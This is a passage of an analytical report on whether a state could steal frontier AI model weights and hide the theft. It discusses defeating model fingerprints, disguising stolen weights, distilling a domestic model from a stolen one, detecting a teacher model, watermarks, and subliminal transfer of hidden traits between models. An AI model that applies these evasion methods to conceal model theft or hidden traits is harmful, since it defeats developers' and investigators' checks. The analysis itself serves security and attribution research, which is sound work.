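Almost all of these results come from openly released models whose makers had no reason to hide which model they had started from. The further training behind Vicuna and Code Llama was meant to improve chat or coding, and any damage to the fingerprint was accidental. A state could deliberately choose changes that damage the fingerprint.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied a hostile owner who serves a model to the public. They completely defeated ten recent fingerprint schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. An owner who can recognise the investigator's questions can tune the model to pass them. It concludes that outside probing can detect accidental changes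 in a model, but that proving a model's identity against a motivated opponent is much harder.

Other evidence suggests that the likeness can survive deliberate attempts to erase it. Tang and colleagues simulated an opponent who knew exactly how their method worked but not which texts the victim would use. The opponent could erase the likeness on texts it chose, but the score stayed above the threshold on the victim's private texts, and stronger attempts mainly made the model worse. The experiment covered two small models and brief training, far less than a state could attempt.

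Disguising a model may also make it worse. Three of the models that best escaped the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues were much worse than their parent at predicting text. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on about 700 altered models and noticed that the few descendants it missed tended to have lost general ability. A thief gains little from a disguise that ruins the model. But the makers of these models were not trying to hide anything, so these results do not show how much quality a careful thief would have to give up.

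It is also unknown whether the results on weights, activations and training order hold for larger models. The largest models in those experiments had about 70 billion weights, well below the size of many current frontier models.

### Llama3-V and Pangu

Two public disputes show how outsiders have noticed undeclared, or apparently undeclared, reuse of a model. On 29 May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, they said it could be trained for under $500 and performed about as well as much larger commercial models. The claim attracted attention, and several people who examined the model saw similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. A user of the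 code-sharing site GitHub described the similarities in a long post.

Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so some likeness was to be expected, but Yicai Global reported that they had the same structure and configuration file. Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written on bamboo strips more than 2,200 years ago, and it made the same mistakes as the Chinese model. TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* explains that the Tsinghua team had trained its model specially for this. A $500 project was unlikely to have acquired the skill independently.

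Within a week, the students conceded that their architecture was "very similar", according to Peng in the South China Morning Post. They then apologised to the model's original authors, saying they had not done full due diligence (Caixin Global, 2024), and took Llama3-V down.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub and accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' distributions of attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates one word to another. HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

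Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), it said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The accuser's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained.

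Huawei's reply explains the copyright notice, since a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation of 0.927. That figure means little, though, unless we know how often independent models score as high, and REEF's results show that a score that looks high can be normal for unrelated models. The case against Llama3-V was stronger because the two models shared a rare skill and made the same errors in it, and because the accused conceded. A government accused of espionage would be more likely to deny it, as Huawei did.

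In both disputes, anyone could download the alleged parent model and compare it with the suspected copy. If a state disguises a stolen model whose weights were never public, only the victim can make that comparison, and the public has to take its word. The victim may be a commercial rival of the accused, and the accused can demand evidence that the victim cannot publish without giving away its own model.

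Several measures could partly solve this problem. The trajectory fingerprint of Tang and colleagues is less than a third of a megabyte, so a developer could deposit one with a trusted body before any theft, as proof that it had not invented the match afterwards. Xu and Sheng propose an independent party that holds developers' fingerprints and rules on disputes. For the training-order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of only some of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let others repeat the calculation.

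### Kept inside, served or released

Premise 4 holds almost by default for a model that stays inside an intelligence service, because outsiders can examine only the text and code that the service sends out. The exception is a leak of the weights. A service that never expected anyone to see its copy would have had little reason to disguise it, and the developer could probably identify an unaltered file within hours.

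The outcome is less certain for a served model. The state can filter questions, add hidden instructions and change the model whenever it likes, which should stop most outsiders from tracing it to the stolen weights. The victim is harder to fool, since it can choose questions in private and knows its own training order. But the state could explain away much of the victim's evidence by saying it had distilled the model through customer accounts, and Kuditipudi and colleagues tried their test on models descended from the original weights, not on models distilled from the original's outputs. Premise 4 is therefore plausible here if it means that the victim could not prove the theft to the world, but doubtful if it means that the victim would not know.

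Further training is least likely to disguise stolen weights if the state releases the model openly. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning would almost certainly fail to hide the model's origin from the developer it was stolen from, and even 700 billion tokens of further training left clear traces in the tests on Llama 2. A determined state might do better, but it would have to defeat future detection methods as well as those it knows about. The state can alter a model it hosts when a new test appears, but copies of a released model remain on other people's computers, where investigators can test them years later.

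## Using the stolen model to teach a domestic one

A state that releases an altered copy of stolen weights runs a high risk that the developer will recognise it. The state can lower that risk by keeping the stolen model secret and training a domestic model on its outputs. The domestic model contains none of the stolen weights, so comparing its weights with the original's would not reveal the theft. The developer has to look for fainter signs that the domestic model was trained on the stolen model's text.

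### How one model teaches another

Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. The trainer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its written reasoning.
3. The trainer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. The student trains on the prompts and answers. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts its weights so that the teacher's next tokens become more probable.

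Training on even a small number of a stronger model's answers can improve a weaker one. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model whose score on 500 maths problems rose from 39.8 to 53.4 per cent after it was trained on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Matching a frontier model across many subjects takes far more text.

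Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate in itself and notes that frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers.

### What the weights add

Anyone who can buy a model's answers through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to the model, can follow these four steps, but someone who has the weights can get more information from each prompt.

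To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An API customer sees the chosen token and at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates, while someone who holds the weights can record the whole list. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses small Pythia models, for which that list has 50,304 entries for each token of text.

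A student can learn from the full list by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its own probabilities are from the teacher's:

L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The trainer averages L over all positions in the text. If the training data includes only the token that the teacher chose, the loss is −ln q for that token. Trainers can also combine the teacher's probabilities with correct answers from another source. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the combined loss as (1 − λ) × L_hard + λ × L_soft. L_hard measures the student against the correct answers, L_soft measures it against the teacher, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

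Suppose the text so far is "The traffic light turned" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each token up or down. The push is the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push if the student sees only "red" | Push if it sees all three probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
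| red | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| green | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| amber | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, L is 0.109 + 0.122 − 0.110, or about 0.12. It would be zero if the two models agreed. Training on the single word "red" pushes "green" down, although the student already rates it too low. If the student saw the teacher finish the same sentence many times, the pushes would average out to those in the last column. The full list of probabilities gives the student that average at once.

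The holder can also have the student write and the teacher score every token, so that the corrections address mistakes the student actually makes. Part of the advantage disappears if the student divides text into different tokens than the teacher does. Tang, Anand and Paulo handled such pairs by comparing only the tokens in both vocabularies.

The holder also gets the teacher's full written reasoning, which customers can only sometimes recover or approximate. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered hidden reasoning from encrypted data that services return to customers. Others have expanded answers and short summaries into artificial reasoning that gave student models much of the benefit of the teacher's actual reasoning.

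A developer that suspects a customer is distilling its model can limit the customer's requests or change the model's answers. It can't do either when a thief runs a stolen copy on the thief's own computers, and it has no account records to search afterwards.

### Six weeks of queries

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic called the operation the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

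If we assume each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the operators collected about 58 billion tokens. The DeepSeek cluster described earlier generated that much in about eight hours. If the stolen model needed ten times as much computing per token, the same cluster would take about three and a half days, and the run would cost roughly $300,000. A state with the weights could therefore generate as much text in half a week as the operators harvested in six weeks, without opening an account.

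Earlier campaigns were smaller. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three other Chinese developers of similar conduct, attributing over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. On the same assumptions, the stolen model would need less than half an hour to write as much text as DeepSeek collected.

The US advisory of September 2026 went further and described distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies allege Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They say DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT and two of Gemini, as well as Grok 4. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies spread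 their requests over several providers, some of which hid information about the customer.

These campaigns suggest that a Chinese laboratory can already get a great deal of frontier-model text without stealing weights. The weights would be most useful for getting what the API limits or withholds, such as full probabilities, complete reasoning, answers on blocked subjects and output from unreleased models.

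### Recognising the teacher

Rawat and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher by measuring how well the student predicts text from each of several candidates. The raw measurement is misleading because some models write text that any other model finds easy to predict. They therefore compared the student with an earlier version of itself:

score = (earlier version's average loss) − (student's average loss)

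The loss is the average of −ln q over the tokens in a candidate's text. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher, because its writing has become most predictable since the earlier version.

The researchers tried this on seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1, and the method picked R1 out of ten candidates every time. In a separate experiment, it could identify the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

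When the researchers used R1's final answers without its written reasoning, the method never picked R1, though random guessing would have been right one time in ten. On one set of problems, R1 wrote an average of 5,086 words, and only 284 of them were the final answer, so the researchers had removed nearly everything the students had learned to imitate. Outsiders face the same problem with a closed model that hides its reasoning.

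The developer can run the original model and save every step of its reasoning. If a state had taught a domestic model with the full reasoning, the developer would be testing under the conditions that gave seven successes out of seven, while independent researchers might be testing under those that gave none. This is an inference from tests on an open model, since nobody has published such a test with a closed developer's private reasoning.

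A close match with the hidden reasoning would also be a clue to what the student was trained on. Ordinary customers see only summaries of that reasoning, so the student's developers would have had to obtain the full version some other way. They could have used stolen weights or the recovery techniques that Chang and colleagues mention. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security researchers found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let them move reasoning from one model to another. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of tricking American models into exposing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

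To use Rawat and colleagues' method, the investigator also needs the probabilities that the student assigns to given text, which an open-weight release provides but a chatbot usually does not. The investigator needs a suitable earlier version of the student as well, but a state could train a student that has no public predecessor.

It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher than to pick the most likely one. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and used other teachers to set the threshold for naming one, they wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. A developer could reduce this problem by training test students on its own model's text and using them to set the threshold.

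*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only the text that models write. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. Llama 3.3, for example, tends to divide a solution into numbered steps, and a small Qwen model often writes "let me". SCOUT then checks whether the student's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher, compared with how close the candidates are to one another.

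Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two students of R1. SCOUT traced all 12 to R1, using either mathematical or conversational questions. With only five questions, it traced between 10 and 12 correctly on average. Rawat and colleagues' method traced all 12 on mathematical questions but at most 4 on conversational ones. SCOUT also produced no false matches when the researchers tested it on 38 other students with the true teacher removed from the list.

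Its accuracy fell sharply when the list included close relatives of the teacher, such as successive releases from one company. Jang and colleagues also found that further training could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tried. They warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that the student never used it.

Shi and colleagues worked from the student's weights instead. Their method generates inputs that the student is especially confident about, then compares the student's outputs with those of each possible teacher. It identified teachers considerably more accurately than earlier methods, but they tested it only on models that classify or generate images. Whether it would work on a language model is unknown.

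### Watermarks that pass to the student

A developer can also mark its text in advance. Several watermarks use a secret key to steer the random choice of tokens while leaving the overall probabilities unchanged, so a reader does not notice the mark. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2026. A student model trained on marked text can pick up a faint trace of the key.

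Chang and colleagues at Meta look for that trace by comparing the student's answers with text the teacher generated under the true key and under 999 decoy keys. The true key would give the closest match by chance only one time in 1,000. They tested three versions of the watermark, which differ in how much preceding text determines the mark, and trained 1,200 students on marked mathematical reasoning for each. At the one-in-1,000 threshold, they detected 79 per cent of students with the version that uses the least preceding text and 45 per cent with the version that uses the most. An older method detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively.

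The trace is not always detectable. In one trial, students that had learned mathematics from marked text showed no detectable trace at that standard when the researchers asked them about everyday matters. When a tenth or less of the training text carried the mark, detection was no better than chance. Compression that left the student usable and further training by reinforcement learning barely affected the trace, but further training on ordinary text weakened it considerably. The largest student had 8.2 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

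This kind of watermark would be more useful for catching API harvesters than for catching weight thieves. The developer's service adds the mark while choosing each token, so a thief who runs the weights without that service can produce unmarked text, and a student trained on that text won't inherit the mark. A detected mark therefore suggests that the student learned from the public service, or from marked text that customers had published.

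The lack of a mark could be slight evidence of theft if the student strongly resembled a model whose public answers all carried one. With a detection rate of 79 per cent, the test would find no mark in 21 per cent of students taught through the API, but in almost all students taught from the stolen weights. An analyst who had put the chance of theft at 5 per cent could then raise it to about 20 per cent. With a detection rate of 45 per cent, the analyst could raise it only to about 9 per cent. Both increases are too large for real laboratories, which mix text from many sources and so make a missing mark less surprising.

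### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any that referred to the animal. A student trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer the same animal.

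The effect was strong when teacher and student began as the same model. The proposed explanation is that imitating the teacher on any text moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights had moved. If both started from the same weights, that direction includes the animal preference. In a model with different starting weights, the same movement does not correspond to that preference.

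Tang, Anand and Paulo used small models with 160 million weights to test how much has to be shared. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
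| The order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore did not strictly require a shared start, but it was usually tiny without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, Qwen students named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, and Llama students in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weak transfer between different models to the way a model represents a trait internally, which is partly specific to that model.

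Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect can also extend beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

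A domestic model normally has its own starting weights, so this effect probably won't help a developer much in finding a student of its stolen model. A strong subliminal trait would suggest that the supposed student had started from the developer's own weights. If those weights had never been public, this would be a case of laundering rather than teaching, and the developer could look for much clearer evidence in the student's weights.

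Traits may spread further through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through natural text, even after filtering. They also found that a student picked up preferences more consistently, and with less training, when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities than when it learned only from the numbers the teacher generated. So the extra information that makes stolen weights a better teacher might also leave more of the teacher's quirks in the student, although nobody has tested this with a frontier model.

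### Why identifying the teacher does not prove theft

These methods are all meant to identify whose text a student learned from. They cannot show how the trainer got that text, because a token has the same effect on the student whether Claude wrote it for a customer or a stolen copy generated it.

A state accused of theft can therefore offer API distillation as an explanation, since American agencies say its companies have practised it since 2024. Just Security notes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API that year. The state would have to admit that the developer's terms of use were broken, but the penalties for that have so far been light, and its accusers have already said publicly that such distillation takes place.

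A positive test should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate of whether the weights were stolen. Suppose a Chinese model would show signs of learning from Claude with 90 per cent probability if its makers had the weights, and 80 per cent if they had only customer accounts. Finding those signs would raise a 5 per cent estimate of theft to 5.6 per cent.

The student may have picked up Claude's habits indirectly, by training on text from another company's model that had learned them first. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it identified DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as the likeliest teachers. They consider the result highly uncertain, partly because they had no suitable earlier version for comparison. Their tests also raised the possibility that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1, so the likeness might have come from a common source.

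Premise 4 is therefore stronger for a student model than for laundered weights, if the stolen model was also on public sale. The developer may well discover that its model was the teacher, but it would still need a document, a witness or evidence of the break-in to show that the state had stolen the weights.

### Signs of an unreleased teacher

As with captured malware, the API explanation is weaker if the evidence points to a model the developer never offered to customers, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The developer could test for this by checking whether the student's habits and mistakes are consistently closer to Model 2's than to those of any model it had sold.

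Even then, the developer would have to rule out one of its public models as the source of the similarity. A company's unreleased model is likely to resemble its public ones, and SCOUT had trouble with such similar models. The developer may also have used the unreleased model to teach a public one, as Anthropic says frontier laboratories routinely do with their own models. A foreign laboratory's model could then have acquired Model 2's traits by training on the public model.

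Text written by the unreleased model could also have leaked even if nobody stole its weights. Some of what the model writes for the developer's own staff may end up in published code or documents. An intruder might have copied saved conversations, someone with legitimate access might have passed them on, or outsiders might have gained access to the model itself, as the contractors did with Mythos Preview.

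The evidence would be strongest if the match covered many unrelated subjects, involved traits that no released model shared, and appeared in a student that predated any release. If an analyst judged such a match fifteen times as likely with stolen weights as without them, the chance of theft would rise from 5 to about 44 per cent, which would justify a serious investigation but would not prove theft.

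### A sudden fall in harvesting

A state with the weights has less need for thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers. If its laboratories suddenly stopped collecting answers this way, the developer might wonder whether they had found a better source.

Like a hacking group that stops opening accounts, though, the laboratories may have moved to another provider's model. They may also have collected enough text, run into better safeguards or decided that their own model was good enough. Or they may have become harder to detect, since the US agencies say the companies deliberately spread their requests so that no single provider can see the whole operation. A developer cannot easily tell whether the harvesting has stopped or moved out of its view.

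The Alibaba campaign shows why the timing would be hard to interpret. Anthropic says the campaign ended on 5 June 2026. A week later, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, and the company disabled access to them worldwide. Any harvesting of those models through its service would have had to stop then, whether or not anyone had stolen the weights.

Continued harvesting would not rule out a theft either. An intelligence service might keep its copy secret from the companies doing the harvesting. Even a laboratory that had received the stolen model would have a reason to keep buying answers from newer models.

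A fall in requests would be more suspicious if the laboratory's models kept acquiring the teacher's traits long afterwards, especially in areas the earlier harvesting had not covered. The developer would need good records of the harvesters' requests and some confidence that it had seen most of their accounts. It could share information with other developers and cloud providers, as the US agencies recommend, to check whether the requests had moved elsewhere.

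## Withholding public release

Premise 5 is that a state protects more than it gives up by withholding a stolen model from release. Releasing a model means letting the public use it, whether through a chatbot, an API or a download. A state that withholds a model can still run it, so it gives up only what public use would have brought in. For example, an intelligence service that uses a stolen model to sift intercepted messages loses nothing by keeping it from the public.

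### Three release policies

A state that wants to hide the theft could keep the stolen model private for good. It could instead release only a model derived indirectly from it, such as a domestic model trained on the stolen model's outputs. Or it could wait until public models had caught up and then release an altered copy.

| Policy | What outsiders can no longer do | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
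| Never release | Question the model or compare its weights | Notice better hacking, purchases of chips or fast progress, or hear from an insider |
| Release only a distant descendant | Find the stolen weights in the released model, or set off a trigger | Test whose answers the model learned from |
| Wait until public models catch up | Notice that the release is better than anything else available | Run every test on the model's answers and, if it is open-weight, on its weights |

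Delaying the release is the least effective way to protect the secret. The model would attract less attention once competitors had caught up, but its fingerprint would remain, so the developer could recognise the copy a year later as easily as on the first day. The release would also be worth less by then, because customers would have other models to choose from. A state with capable developers of its own would probably do better to release a descendant and keep the stolen model private.

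### What the state gives up

A state that withholds a stolen model from the public probably gives up little revenue. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by serving a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that the developer has not yet released and that performs unusually well for its price. Even then, he expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its best model.

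The thief could also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would also be able to expose the theft.

Influence abroad may matter more to a state than revenue. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. They release the weights openly and undercut American prices. Remler argues that wide adoption makes other countries dependent on Chinese systems and so gives the Communist Party leverage over those countries. A better model would presumably be adopted more widely.

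But China can pursue this influence with the models it already has. If it withholds a stolen model, it gives up only the extra adoption that model would have gained compared with the best domestic one. It also gives up only the extra feedback from users, which shows a developer where its model fails. Chinese companies already have plenty of users to learn from. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, according to Remler.

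States with an AI industry can also win prestige with domestic models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 prominent people in Silicon Valley praised the open-weight GLM-5.2 for matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A state with no AI industry would gain much more prestige from a frontier model, but it would have the most trouble explaining where the model came from.

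### How long the lead lasts

A stolen model loses much of its advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

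The measured lag of open models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 sets of test questions and finds a lag of four to six months on public sets but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, which may explain the difference.

If a state steals a newly released model, it may therefore have between four and ten months before anyone can download an equally capable one. It would have longer with an unreleased model. For example, if the developer would have taken another three months to release something as good, the range becomes seven to thirteen months.

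In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo replies that misuse does not require the newest model. That is a good answer to the worry about newer closed models, but open-weight models are different. Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, the thief still has that ability but no longer needs the stolen weights for it.

A state's reasons for keeping the model private would also usually grow stronger over time. A year after the theft, a public release might bring almost no benefit, while the sanctions that could follow exposure would be as severe as before.

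### Speeding up AI research

A state gives up the least by withholding the stolen model when it uses the model to speed up its own AI research. That research produces new training methods, better software and experiment designs, which domestic laboratories can use in their own models. If the state uses the stolen model to find a way to train with half the computing power, it can build a domestic model that way, sell it to the public and credit its own scientists. It then gets the revenue and prestige without releasing the stolen model. The new model would not carry the stolen model's fingerprint unless the stolen model also wrote its training data.

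Banerjee considers speeding up AI research the best reason to steal an unreleased model. In his example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its AI research five times as fast, and a thief uses a copy to speed up its own research by the same factor. That would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

Recent evidence shows a smaller but substantial effect. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace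 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A thief might also have gained something from an earlier model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models in mid-July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

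To double the pace of progress, AI has to do much more than double the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Researchers' ideas are only one source of progress, since models also improve because developers train them with more computing. Doubling the overall pace through ideas alone therefore takes ideas that improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, then:

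pace of new ideas ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Progressing two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a thief might gain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose the thief's laboratory has as many researchers as the victim's but a tenth of the computing for experiments, and the stolen model multiplies research labour by ten. In the table, 1 is the victim's pace before it had AI help.

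| Laboratory | Calculation | Pace of new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, with the model | √(10 × 1) | 3.2 |
| Thief, before the theft | √(1 × 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Thief, with the stolen model | √(10 × 0.1) | 1.0 |

The theft would make the thief's research about three times as fast, cutting the victim's lead in speed from tenfold to about threefold. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a Chinese laboratory already gets some help from its own models and the stolen one would compete with experiments for scarce chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing to running their own models as ordinary users have. A thief with few chips would get much less work from the same model.

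An internal model might also contain some of its developer's secrets. Banerjee notes that if the developer trained it on internal documents, a thief could extract their contents by questioning the model. A commenter on his post doubted that such documents are in the training data.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines a theft of this kind. Dean (2025) explains its assumptions in *Security Forecast*. In the scenario, China is about six months behind the leading American company until early 2027, when it steals the weights of that company's best model, Agent-2, and cuts its lag to two or three months. These numbers are forecasts, not evidence of what a real thief would gain.

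In the scenario, the US government discovers the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security, but China still benefits. Dean notes that a lead in automated research can compound, since each better model helps to build the next. A stolen research model might therefore provide a lasting benefit even if the thief could use it for only a few months, whereas a model stolen to serve customers would soon be out of date.

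### Would faster progress give the theft away?

Outsiders might notice that a country's models had begun to improve faster than its known chips and staff could explain. Epoch AI considers several ordinary ways for a laboratory with little computing to keep up:

- **Its own inventions.** DeepSeek has devised methods that save computing, and scarcity pushes a laboratory to look for more. Richer laboratories have talented researchers too, and can afford more experiments.
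- **Other laboratories' methods.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing for training.
- **New staff.** Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them.
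- **Distillation.** This might cut the computing a laboratory needs several times over. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.
- **More chips.** A laboratory can smuggle them or rent them through the cloud.

Epoch AI doubts that better methods and distillation can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It also thinks that copying and distillation mainly help a laboratory catch up, and that only the laboratory's own inventions could take it past the leaders. Catching up is very weak evidence of theft because so many other things could explain it. Overtaking the leaders with a tenth of their computing power would be harder to explain, but a real breakthrough or a large stock of undeclared chips could still account for it.

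A change in pace is also hard to notice when estimates of the starting point differ. Axios reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, while a Stanford report suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. In *AI 2027*, the theft shortens China's lag by three or four months, which is less than the spread among published estimates of how far behind open-weight models are.

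Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 at 158 (range 155 to 166). The ranges overlap, so even the order of the two models is not quite certain.

The best evidence of faster progress may also stay inside the laboratory. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. If outsiders could miss a doubling of the pace at a company that sells its models worldwide, they could more easily miss one in a secret government programme.

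### Silence as evidence

When a state withholds its best work, outsiders may notice that it is missing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed such an absence during the Second World War. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. *An Early History of Heavy Water* relates that Flyorov, by then serving in the air force near Voronezh, went to the local university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. The journals no longer carried anything by the fission researchers he knew of.

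According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a fission bomb and urged him to start a Soviet programme.

Flyorov's inference was good because fission had been an exciting new subject, and physicists in several countries had ordinary reasons to publish on it. But he could not tell from the silence how far the work had got or what the weapon would look like. The silence also had another possible explanation, because the war had drawn many physicists into other military work. The Soviet government had other evidence too. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, reports that shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence had already learned of large British and American efforts to build such a weapon.

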